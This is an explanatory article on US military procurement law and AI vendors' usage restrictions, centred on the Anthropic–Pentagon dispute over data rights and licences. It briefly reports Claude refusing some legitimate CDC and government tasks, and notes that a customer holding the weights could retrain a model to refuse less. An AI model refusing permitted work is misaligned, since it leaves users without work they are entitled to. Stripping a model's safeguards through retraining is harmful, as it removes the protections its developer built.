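# Defense procurement rules and vendors' safety limits on military AI

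## Military procurement and the three kinds of vendor limit

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence from commercial companies, some of which want to limit how the military uses it. Their ability to do so depends largely on defense procurement rules, which are the statutes, regulations and contract terms under which a government buys weapons, software and services. This account focuses on US law because the main disputes about AI have arisen in the United States, between technology companies and the Defense Department (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

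The best-documented case concerns Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would run inside a Palantir system, on AWS computers, at a security rating of Impact Level 6. The Pentagon reserves that rating for classified data up to one level below top secret, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

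Anthropic's model came with a usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. By January 2026, the version for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop those prohibitions, and Anthropic has asked an appeals court to reconsider a ruling that let the exclusion stand, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The same questions now apply to other companies. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed new agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI,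 Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS, as well as one with Google.

### What enforces each limit

A vendor in Anthropic's position may want a usage restriction, a guardrail or update control. These work by different means and fail in different ways, though people often call all three "safeguards".

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids the customer certain uses, whether or not the law allows them. Anthropic's two prohibitions are usage restrictions and rely only on the customer's promise to comply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not technically enforce it or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying in February 2026 that government use of Claude was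 "in line with our Usage Policy". A vendor that cannot see the prompts has to take much of the customer's compliance on trust. If the customer breaks the promise, the vendor may learn of it late or never, and any legal remedy comes after the prohibited use.

A guardrail is a technical safeguard that makes a model refuse certain requests, or makes a surrounding system flag or block them. Developers build guardrails in two places. They can train the model itself to decline, for example when someone asks for help with a chemical weapon. They can also run a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers and may stop the ones it rates as dangerous. The difference matters a good deal in a military setting. A trained refusal goes wherever the model goes and needs no further action from the vendor, while a classifier protects nothing unless somebody keeps it running. Claude Gov has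 only a weak form of the latter: a monitor that records risk scores, cannot intervene, and does not show the scores to Anthropic. OpenAI took another route with its Pentagon agreement. It says that it runs its models only in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its classifiers, a claim that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman examined in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

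Guardrails can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave refusals more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that restrictions Anthropic encodes into Claude had more than once stopped tasks for government users. The California judge had stressed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company with no access to a delivered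 model has still shaped, in training, what that model will and won't do.

Update control is the power to decide whether, when and how a deployed model is changed or replaced. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical values that training produces. Whoever holds the weights and the computers that run them has update control, because they can keep the old version, install a new one or switch the model off. After Anthropic gives Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a defense contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one and offer it as a replacement rather than patch the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before they approve it.

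In this arrangement, Anthropic loses control over updates at delivery and regains it only when the customer wants the next model. In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. This demand for new models gives vendors some leverage, since they decide what goes into each version. It also explains the government's fear, which its lawyer Eric Hamilton described in court, that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. A vendor could change a model on its own servers, or that model's classifiers, in the middle of an operation unless the contract or the system's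 design prevented it. It could change a static model on military systems only by supplying a replacement, which the Pentagon would have the chance to test.

### The parties to a military AI contract

The key government official is the contracting officer, who has authority to sign, change and end a contract. The commanders and analysts who use the software usually lack this authority, and their informal assurances about how the military will use a model do not bind the government.

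The company that signs with the government is the prime contractor. It may hire subcontractors for parts of the work, and they have contracts with the prime contractor but not with the government. In software deals, the model developer trains the model, an integrator builds it into a larger system for the military, often as prime contractor, and a cloud host supplies the computers. In the Claude case, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and AWS the cloud host, and most military users used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

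Selling through an integrator complicates every vendor limit. Anthropic may have a usage restriction in its agreement with an integrator, but the Pentagon has not signed that agreement. Unless the integrator carries the restriction into its own contract with the government, the developer would ordinarily have a claim against the integrator and not against the military. Tillipman (2026) argues more generally in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when an integrator is involved, rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts, and the developer's direct agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses the model.

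A company can also be a direct contractor for some work and a supplier to another contractor for other work. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, while Claude continued to reach classified networks through Palantir. The two arrangements may have had different terms, so whether a particular use of Claude was allowed could depend on which contract covered it.

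### Licences and ownership

Copyright law gives the owner of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence is permission for someone else to do some of those things on stated conditions. A customer who "buys" software normally gets a copy, or access to one, together with a licence. The vendor still owns the program and can license it to others.

Much like other customers, the government rarely takes ownership of intellectual property that a contractor creates, as the law firm PilieroMazza explained in *DoD Releases Intellectual Property Guidebook*. Even when a contractor grants "unlimited rights", the government receives only a licence. Procurement lawyers call the government's permissions "data rights", a term that covers copyrights and trade secrets but not patents or trademarks.

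Different parties can own an AI model, hold a copy of it and have permission to use it. The Pentagon can hold a copy of Claude Gov on its own systems without owning it, and it can have permission to use an OpenAI model that never leaves OpenAI's cloud. It can also have both a copy and permission, with usage restrictions limiting that permission to some purposes. Anthropic's commercial terms from 2024, for instance, allow customers to use its services only in compliance with an acceptable use policy. A customer who goes beyond such a term may be doing something the licence never allowed. Permission to use a current model doesn't by itself oblige the vendor to supply future ones.

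### How the legal sources rank

Statutes rank just below the Constitution. Congress has legislated on military data rights, commercial purchasing and the exclusion of risky suppliers, and no agency can use a contract to avoid a statute that binds it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government contracts, ranks next. The Pentagon's supplement, the DFARS, adds to the FAR and applies it to military buying. According to the Department of Defense's *Subpart 201.3*, the DFARS contains requirements of law, Pentagon-wide policies, deviations from the FAR, and other policies with a significant effect on contractors. A companion volume of guidance covers lesser procedures.

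Memos and handbooks, such as Hegseth's strategy memo and the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), rank lower still. The memo is consistent with that ranking, because the "Barrier Removal Board" it set up to clear obstacles to AI projects can waive only "non-statutory requirements".

The contract ranks last, but it matters most to the vendor. *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, a guide for Congress (Carpenter, Trout and Fiorentino, 2024), stresses that the contract, rather than the FAR, binds the contractor. Officials must therefore write a rule or policy into the contract before the vendor is obliged to follow it. In his memo, for example, Hegseth objected to vendors' usage policies but did not cancel any. Instead, he told procurement officials to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. That language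 would let the Pentagon use an AI system for every purpose the law permits.

If a contract lacks a clause that the FAR requires, a court or other tribunal may treat the clause as included, so a vendor cannot always rely on the omission. An agency may sometimes deviate from the FAR, including for a whole class of contracts. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction agreement", which covers research, prototypes and some follow-on production and lies outside the FAR. Statutes still apply to such agreements, but the parties negotiate most of the terms that the FAR would otherwise supply. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was of this type.

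The government is rewriting the FAR. Wakeman (2026), in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, reported in June that the long-planned rewrite had reached formal rulemaking, with changes ranging from contract protests to security requirements. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, a second round covers 16 parts of the regulation, including Part 12 on commercial purchases. Agencies can change the regulation through rulemaking, but only Congress can change the statutes it implements.

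### The two basic positions

Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on more than their public exchanges suggest. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, which the Pentagon has never needed a court ruling to do. They disagree about whether a company that sells to the military may hold it to limits stricter than the law.

The Pentagon's answer rests on accountability. The elected president and Congress, together with the defense secretary the president appoints, decide what lawful military action the country takes, while software suppliers are unelected. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that command over the armed forces and their operations lies with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The practical argument is that a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will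 work, and cannot stop to argue with a vendor about what its policy means. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stressed this "operational uncertainty", while granting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Some people who do not want to loosen limits on the Pentagon share part of the worry about accountability. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that limits set by contract are undemocratic and also brittle, since a new chief executive or board could quietly give them up.

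Vendors answer that they know where their models fail, and that they may choose what they sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". In its legal complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company added that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. On this view, a usage restriction resembles the operating limits that come with any dangerous machine, and Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. The reliability argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, and it would weaken if better models passed serious tests, including the Pentagon's own. Amodei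 objects to mass surveillance on different grounds. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. A more reliable model would make that easier, so here the vendor's case has to rest on its freedom to refuse a sale and on the claim that the law has fallen behind.

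## How development funding decides the military's rights in data and software

When a company develops technology for the Pentagon that it does not sell to the public, what the military may do with the resulting data and software depends largely on who paid for the development. A company that paid for the work itself can keep the results from its competitors, but officials can give them to anyone if the government paid. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense reminded its buyers that Congress wants the department to avoid paying "more than once for the same work". But companies will invest less of their own money if a sale to the military hands the results to their rivals.

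Until early 2026 the Pentagon set its rights with two contract clauses, 252.227-7013 for technical data (recorded technical information, such as drawings and repair manuals) and 252.227-7014 for software. New contracts use a single clause, 252.227-7989, for both. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* made this change, effective 1 February 2026. The deviation replaces the standard rules for a whole class of contracts until the Pentagon rescinds it or writes it into the DFARS. The Pentagon had proposed a similar merger of the two sets of rules in the Federal Register (2010).

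The merger kept the old categories of rights but introduced drafting errors. The label for restricted software still cites clause -7014, which no longer exists, and one rule refers to exceptions numbered 12 to 15 in a list that stops at 11. Contracts signed before the merger generally keep the old clauses.

### The funding test

Development counts as exclusively private if the company charged every cost to its overhead accounts or to work outside government contracts. Overhead counts as private even though government contracts often help to pay for it. Development is exclusively government-funded if no private money went into it. Anything in between is "mixed funding", and the regulation sets no minimum share. A company that paid 95 percent of the cost therefore gets the same standard rights as one that paid 5 percent. A company also can't create mixed funding by overspending on a fixed-price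 contract, because the extra cost of finishing the work doesn't count.

Officials apply the test to the smallest practicable part of a product. For software, the Pentagon gives the example of a sub-routine that performs a specific function. A company can keep tight restrictions on a separable component it paid for, even if public money funded the rest of the system.

A program counts as "developed" once it has run successfully and tests have given skilled people good reason to expect it to work as intended. If a program reached this point before the company's government contract began, the company has strong evidence that the original version was privately funded.

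### The standard licences

The government gets unlimited rights in data or software when it has paid for all of the development. It may use, change, copy and disclose the material "in any manner, and for any purpose whatsoever", and may let others do the same.

When the government and the company both pay for development, the government receives government purpose rights. Officials may use the material within the government without restriction. They may share it outside the government only for government purposes, which include competitive purchasing, work with allied defense organisations and sales to foreign governments. Recipients must sign a nondisclosure agreement or hold a contract with equivalent terms. Only the company may use the material commercially while these rights last, which is normally five years unless the parties negotiate a different period. The period starts when they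 sign the contract that requires the development, not when the company delivers. After it ends, the government has unlimited rights.

Limited rights apply to technical data about things that a company developed entirely with its own money. The government may use and change the data internally, but it needs the company's written permission to manufacture from the data or release them outside the government. It may release them without permission for emergency repairs, or share them with certain contractors that help officials oversee a project and with foreign governments that need to evaluate the product.

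Restricted rights are the equivalent for privately funded software. The government may run a program on one computer at a time, make backup copies and modify it. It may transfer the program to another agency if it destroys its own copies. Outside contractors may work on the software for a few listed purposes, such as fixing faults, combining it with other programs or responding to "urgent tactical situations", but they may not reverse engineer it.

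Limited and restricted rights have no standard expiry date, but the government gains unlimited rights in material that the company publishes or releases without restrictions. For small businesses in two federal research programs, the government has only limited or restricted rights for 20 years, and then permanent government purpose rights.

The government and a company can also agree on specifically negotiated rights, regardless of who paid for development. The company may sell the government a broader licence than the standard one, or the government may accept a narrower one in return for, say, a lower price. But the government may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software.

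Restricted rights are a poor fit for large AI models. These models usually run on many processors at once and serve many users. The standard licence allows use on one computer and, unless the contract provides otherwise, one terminal. The Pentagon would have to buy wider rights to use the model at scale. The company must negotiate promptly if asked, but it doesn't have to agree, which gives a company that funded its own model bargaining power.

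### Rights that do not depend on funding

The government gets unlimited rights in some material regardless of who paid to develop the product. The most important exception to the funding rule covers technical data necessary for installation, operation, maintenance or training (of people, not AI models), so that the armed forces can run and repair what they buy. It excludes detailed manufacturing or process data on how the company makes the product. These rights do not usually extend to upgrades, Trope adds in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for Business Law Today.

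Unlimited rights also cover studies and test data that a contract specifically calls for, and any software manuals that the company must deliver. If a contract calls for a study of how often a target-recognition model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the Pentagon can share the results with anyone, including the developer's competitors. It can do the same with a required manual that explains when the model becomes unreliable.

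### Claiming a restriction and defending it

A company must submit with its offer a list of the data and software it wants to restrict, giving the basis for each claim, the category of rights and the name of whoever is making the claim. If the company leaves out the list, officials give it a chance to supply one, but will not award it the contract without it. After the award, the company can add items only if it has new information or left something out by accident, and it cannot add an accidentally omitted item if listing it would have materially affected the choice of winner.

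Officials may consider these restrictions when they compare offers, but they may not exclude a product merely because it comes with restrictions the company is entitled to impose. They also may not require a company, as a condition of winning the contract, to give the government more than the standard rights.

The company must then mark what it delivers with one of the prescribed labels. If it delivers software without a label, officials presume that the government has unlimited rights. The company has six months to ask for a correction and must show that the omission was accidental. The government owes it nothing for any disclosure in the meantime. If a label does not follow the prescribed format, the company has 60 days to fix it before officials may ignore or remove it.

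If software might run in combat, a company may not, without written permission, insert code that delays it in order to display a licence notice, "or otherwise cause such interference or delay". The Pentagon would be stretching the rule if it cited those last words against a guardrail, because "such" ties them to licence notices, and a model that refuses a request is not displaying one.

Neither the list nor the label proves that a restriction is valid. A contracting officer with reasonable grounds for doubt can ask for an explanation and issue a written challenge. The company has 60 days to respond, unless the officer grants an extension, and must have kept records that support its claim. The officer normally decides within another 60 days. Officers can issue challenges up to six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later, and at any time if the company's claim was fraudulent.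 An August 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025) replaced "restrictive markings" with "asserted restrictions" in parts of the old text, which better describes what officials examine.

The Pentagon cannot use this procedure, or even request information about a claim, just because it needs wider rights. Officials who have no other grounds must negotiate. If the company loses and appeals, as contractors have done in past disputes over markings, the government must respect the restriction until the appeal ends. The agency head can override that protection in "urgent or compelling circumstances", which could matter a good deal in wartime.

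These protections also cover companies that have no contract with the government. An integrator must include the same clause in its agreements with suppliers of noncommercial software, and it may not use the award of a subcontract as leverage to obtain their rights. A supplier can deliver restricted material directly to the government and can often defend its own claims. No such rule requires the integrator to pass on a usage restriction, so an AI developer that sells through an integrator may have stronger protection against copying than against uses it prohibits.

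### Copying and disclosure, but not missions

The standard licences do not distinguish between military missions. All of them cover "use", and their limits concern who may have the material, how many computers may run it and whether anyone may exploit it commercially. Limited rights come closest to restricting a purpose because they forbid manufacturing, but that rule protects the company's sales. Under restricted rights, for example, a soldier may run the software on the one permitted computer to translate a document or to choose a target.

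The list of asserted restrictions also has no obvious place for safety concerns. According to the notes on the Department of War's form, private development is generally the only basis for restricting the government's rights, so a company could hardly justify a restriction by claiming that its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Officials may also remove any label the company invents to say so, because it would not follow the prescribed formats.

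A company might try to negotiate a mission limit instead, but the clause does not allow a licence to give the government less than restricted rights. Those rights let the government run the program on one computer for any purpose, so a licence that prohibited surveillance or autonomous weapons would arguably fall below the minimum.

A company might get around this problem by granting the minimum rights without conditions and attaching conditions only to the extra rights that a large model needs. For example, it could permit use on thousands of processors for logistics and intelligence analysis but not for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could still use the model on one computer without those limits. The text supports this argument, but the drafters were probably thinking about piracy and competition, and a court might not accept a restriction so far from those concerns.

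Putting the mission limit in a separate contract term could also fail, at least for a subcontractor, because the standard clause bars any other clause from expanding or reducing the government's rights in a supplier's software. A vendor that wants mission limits has a better chance outside these rules, where it can sell commercial software under its own licence or negotiate an other transaction agreement.

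### Are model weights software?

All of this assumes that officials know which rules apply to a model's weights. The DFARS does not mention weights. Its definitions support several ways of classifying them, and the choice has large consequences.

Model weights are arguably software because the Pentagon defines the term broadly, to include algorithms, formulae and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced". Nobody can reproduce a trained model without its weights. The argument against this is that a computer program consists of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer do something, while weights are numbers that the computer needs other code to combine.

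Weights also fit the definition of a computer database, which is any collection of data that a computer can process. The Pentagon expressly excludes databases from its definition of software but does not give them a separate licence category. A scientific or technical database would therefore count as technical data, and weights could qualify as one.

If weights are technical data, the Pentagon could use the exception for operation and maintenance to claim unlimited rights in them, even if the company had paid for all the development, because nobody can operate a model without its weights. The company might reply that weights are detailed manufacturing or process data, which the exception excludes, but that description fits a training recipe much better than the finished weights.

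If weights are software, the clause the company signs does not apply this exception to them. The accompanying instructions to officials are less clear, because their list of material subject to unlimited rights begins with technical data and software together. The clause should prevail, since it is what binds the contractor. Treating a working model's weights as software also seems more natural, because the weights and the code are useful only together. But a developer with a lot at stake would be unwise to rely on a definition that was not written with AI in mind.

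Lawyers who advise contractors are similarly cautious. The law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026) that the terms "computer software" and "technical data" are hard to apply to weights and embeddings, and sometimes do not apply at all. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or images.

Official guidance has a term for weights but does not settle their legal status. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a supplement to its guidebook on intellectual property strategies for AI. According to Trope, it lists weights as "Model Data" and notes that they determine whether the government can maintain a model, retrain it and change its behaviour. It also tells officials to plan how they will secure rights to weights and training data. But "Model Data" is a planning label, and the class deviation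 issued five months later does not use it.

Trope counted nine references to retraining in the supplement's fifteen pages and criticised it for not specifying who would do it. This matters for guardrails because retraining can adapt a model to tasks its developer trained it to refuse. Even restricted rights allow the government to modify software, so if weights are software and the Pentagon holds a copy, its staff could apparently retrain the model to refuse less, without asking the developer.

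Training data are a separate item and fit the definition of a database more easily. They are also becoming a separate cost. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) reported that a Senate draft of the defense bill for 2025 would have required budgets to include datasets for continually improving government AI.

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a simpler division of rights. Contractors would keep their base models, and the government would own its data and any works derived from that data, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The two sides could still argue about whether a model tuned on government data is a derived work.

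### Rights without a copy

A licence to copy or modify weights is of little use to a customer that does not have them. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that deliverables have no value until the government has both the material and a licence to use it. If a company provides a model only as an online service, the Pentagon may never receive the weights. The law firm Burr & Forman told contractors in *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* to expect clearer delivery requirements and to match every required item with its licence.

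If the contract includes a deferred-ordering clause, the Pentagon can also wait to order software that the company first created under the contract. The deadline is three years after officials accept the last of the other items or three years after termination, whichever is later. A company that tunes a model with public money could therefore have to hand over the new weights long after it thought it had finished. The clause does not cover a base model that existed before the contract.

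### An invented example: a model tuned for target recognition

In a hypothetical case, a company spends $40 million of its own money to train a base model that recognises objects in images. It has never offered the model to the public, so the noncommercial rules apply. The Pentagon then pays $10 million, charged directly to a contract, to tune the model for target recognition. The contract requires the company to deliver the tuned model, and both sides accept that weights are software.

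The outcome depends on how the company tunes the model. It could leave the base weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small additional file that modifies the base model's output when the two run together. Or it could adjust all the original weights and deliver a single new model.

| Item delivered | Who paid | Rights in the first five years | Rights after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate base model | Company, $40 million | Restricted | Restricted |
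| Separate adapter | Pentagon, $10 million | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Single blended model | Both, $50 million | Government purpose | Unlimited |
| Test results and manual required by the contract | Either | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With an adapter, the company keeps most of its commercial position. The Pentagon could give the adapter to a competitor, but the adapter would be useless without the base model. If the tuning cost $13 million under a $10 million fixed-price contract, the company's extra $3 million would not make the adapter a mixed-funding product.

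The company loses much more with a blended model. The Pentagon could immediately give the whole model to a competitor for government work. Five years after the contract was signed, it could let that competitor sell the model commercially. The company would still own its original base model, but the blended version would contain much of what the $40 million had bought.

The law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings warned that the government may claim that tuned weights were "developed under contract" even if the base model was entirely private. If the weights therefore counted as developed exclusively with public money, the Pentagon would immediately have unlimited rights in them. That reading seems inconsistent with a funding test that considers all of the development, since most of the model's abilities came from the private training. The firm nevertheless sees no clear answer in the regulations.

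The company could argue that even the blended model is separable. It could subtract the old weights from the new ones to show exactly what the tuning changed, then claim that only those changes belong to the publicly funded part. The subtraction is easy, but the changes do nothing on their own and hardly resemble a sub-routine with a specific function. An adapter is a much safer basis for the claim, but a company that wants to rely on one needs to choose it before the work starts and name the base model in its list of restrictions.

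## Purchasing routes and the vendor's standard licence

Unlike the target-recognition company in the last example, the leading AI developers have offered their models to the public, so the funding test seldom determines what the Pentagon may do with them. As Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology, federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software. They accept the vendor's own licence, so a usage restriction can enter the contract simply because it was in the vendor's standard terms.

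### What counts as commercial software

The Pentagon's definition covers software developed or regularly used for nongovernmental purposes, if the company has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. Software also qualifies if it will be on public sale in time for delivery, or if it needs only minor modification to meet the contract's requirements. A public chatbot clearly qualifies. Claude Gov is less clear, because Anthropic made it for national security customers. It would qualify if its differences from the public Claude amounted to a minor modification, but the definition doesn't specify how much retraining counts as minor.

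Public money matters much less for commercial software. The Department of War's funding rules cover technical data about a commercial product that the government helped to develop, but not commercial software. For that software, the department can require the vendor to document the changes the government paid for, and little else. If the target-recognition company had sold its base model to the public, and the tuning had been minor, it could have avoided the danger of a blended model. This assumes that model weights are software. If a court decided that they were technical data, the funding rules would apply to any part the government had paid for.

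Several rules favour commercial buying. The rewritten Part 12 of the FAR, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial products when these meet their needs, and to have their prime contractors use commercial components as far as practicable. The Pentagon adopted the new text on 1 February 2026 through the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. That document also lets officials use commercial procedures for anything sold by a "nontraditional" contractor, broadly a company that has not recently worked under the government's full cost-accounting standards. Once the Pentagon has bought a product as commercial, later buyers must normally treat it as commercial too, unless a senior procurement official decides otherwise.

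Buying through commercial procedures does not guarantee a commercial licence. The licensing rules define commercial software separately, and a start-up's custom military model might not meet that definition. If it doesn't, the funding test would probably apply.

### The default licence and its two exceptions

The FAR's *12.212 Computer software* requires agencies to acquire commercial software "under licenses customarily provided to the public" if those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. The DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* sets nearly the same rule for the Pentagon, which takes the public licence unless the terms are "inconsistent with Federal procurement law or do not otherwise satisfy user needs". Officials can obtain further rights from a vendor only by mutual agreement.

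Under the old FAR, the government "shall have only those rights" that the licence specifies. The rewritten FAR changes "shall" to "should". This probably makes little difference to the Pentagon, because its own supplement still ties its rights to the licence and adds that "no contract clause governs" them. The FAR wording could change again during formal rulemaking. The consulting firm HKA explained in *U.S. Department of War Memo* that the Pentagon's supplement would go through the same process during 2026.

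The exception for conflict with procurement law mainly removes promises that no official has the power to make, such as an open-ended indemnity. A licence term banning use in autonomous weapons is not such a promise, and neither the FAR nor the DFARS text on commercial software obliges a vendor to license every lawful use. The Pentagon could try to change this by regulation, since "procurement law" arguably includes properly adopted agency regulations. A policy memo would give it a much weaker argument.

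The exception for needs leaves more room for argument. An office that wants a model to summarise maintenance reports has no need for autonomous weapons, so a licence that prohibits them meets that office's needs. But the Pentagon could reasonably reply that it needs a tool without mission limits, even if the first users would never reach them, because software spreads between offices and nobody can predict in peacetime what a commander will need in a war. Courts generally let agencies define their own needs, so the Pentagon would have a good chance of winning this argument.

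If a vendor's public licence terms do not meet the Pentagon's needs, the exception gives officials a good reason to turn down the restricted product, but no right to have the same product without the restriction. They must negotiate for the extra rights and list them in the contract, or buy something else. The vendor can refuse or ask for more money.

### Standard terms that do not survive

No agency can accept a typical software licence in full, because companies write these licences for private customers, who can agree to terms that officials cannot. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that most of the terms it negotiated in such licences were illegal or improper, even though the law largely determined the outcome in advance.

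The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for the whole government, deals with the problem by writing corrections into every contract. GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023) changes a vendor's licence in these ways:

- **Indemnities:** The government does not have to cover the vendor's future losses or legal costs if the promise would break the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. An employee who clicks "I agree" does not revive the promise.
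- **Governing law:** Federal law replaces the vendor's choice of state or foreign law, its chosen court and any special deadline for bringing a claim.
- **Arbitration and court orders:** Binding arbitration needs specific authorisation in agency guidance. A court or other tribunal can order the government to do something, or to pay legal fees, only where a statute explicitly provides for it.
- **Renewal:** A subscription does not renew automatically. An authorised official has to agree.
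- **Suspension:** The vendor may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows. If it believes the government has broken the licence, it must keep performing while it pursues a claim.
- **Audits:** The vendor can keep a right to audit the customer's compliance, but pays for the audit itself.
- **Later changes:** The vendor may change minor terms on its own, but a material change needs the government's agreement.

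A prohibition on autonomous weapons is not on this list, so it still applies. A software company normally enforces its usage policy by suspending the customer's account, but these terms remove that power unless the contract restores it.

GSA's corrections apply only to contracts that include them. When the Pentagon buys directly, it uses the FAR's standard commercial clause. Officials can adapt much of that clause to commercial practice, but not the paragraphs on disputes, payment and unauthorised obligations, which implement statutes. Open-ended indemnities are therefore unenforceable in direct purchases too, and the vendor must keep working during a dispute. The Pentagon does not automatically get GSA's rule on later changes, and would be wise to add a similar one to its contracts.

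### Usage policies that change online

AI companies usually publish their usage policies on a website and reserve the right to revise them. In a GSA contract, the policy both sides accepted at the start can remain in force, but the vendor cannot freely change it. GSA treats a change as material if it alters the government's rights or obligations, raises prices, lowers the overall level of service or limits another right in the contract. A new ban on autonomous weapons would clearly be material, so the vendor could post it for other customers, but it would not bind the government until both sides signed a modification. When GSA adopted the rule in 2018, it explained that terms agreed at award take precedence over a vendor's later unilateral changes.

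Smaller edits are harder to classify. Suppose the original policy prohibits "fully autonomous weapons" and the vendor later adds a note that the phrase includes drones that choose their own targets after launch. The vendor would call this a clarification, but the Pentagon might see it as a new restriction. The answer could depend on the exact clause in the contract. GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018), which covers contracts under other parts of the FAR, treats a change to the government's rights as material only if it is significant.

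A vendor also needs to make sure that its policy is in the contract. Under the FAR, the government's rights come from the licence in an addendum to the contract. If the contract only links to a web page for the policy, the parties may disagree about which version they accepted. Including a dated copy avoids that dispute.

Whether a conflicting term overrides the vendor's licence also depends on where it appears in the contract. GSA ranks the licence above the technical specification but below the schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying. If officials described the purchase in that schedule as "an AI model for all lawful military uses", they could argue that the description overrides the vendor's prohibition. If the same words appeared in the specification, the licence would override them. A vendor's lawyers therefore have to read the whole contract, even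 if the usage policy is unchanged.

If the contract covers only the current model, the vendor can offer the next one under a stricter policy, and the Pentagon can decline it. If the contract already promises later models, a stricter policy would be a material change, and the vendor would need the Pentagon's agreement.

### One restriction on five routes

The strength of a restriction depends a good deal on how officials buy the model. Tillipman set out the main routes in Washington Technology. Applied to the restriction "no fully autonomous weapons", they work as follows:

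| Route | Default draft | Who must bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The vendor's public licence | The Pentagon, to remove the restriction |
| Add-on to an enterprise licence | The existing agreement | Whichever side wants to change that agreement |
| GSA schedule order | The agreement GSA negotiated | The vendor or GSA; the Pentagon's buyer has little say |
| Negotiated contract under FAR Part 15 | The Pentagon's request for proposals | The vendor, to add the restriction |
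| Other transaction agreement | None | Both sides |

Commercial purchase favours the vendor even more than the Anthropic dispute might suggest. Anthropic had already loosened its policy for Pentagon work, so an official who accepted the public licence as written would have faced more prohibitions than the two that caused the dispute. According to Washington Technology, an agency that wants broader rights often has to give the vendor something in return. Tillipman concluded that usage restrictions are "the consequence of the government buying commercial products on commercial terms" rather than an "exotic demand".

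The government's own rules put the vendor's terms first, which is a strong answer to the charge that vendors are usurping military authority. The same rules leave the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere, so they do not show that it ought to accept any particular restriction. Officials cannot easily reverse the default with a standard clause of their own. Under the rewritten Part 12, they may add a clause that is not on the approved list only if their agency has authorised a deviation or its FAR supplement calls for the clause. The Pentagon would have to take one of those steps before it could routinely put "any lawful use" language into its commercial contracts.

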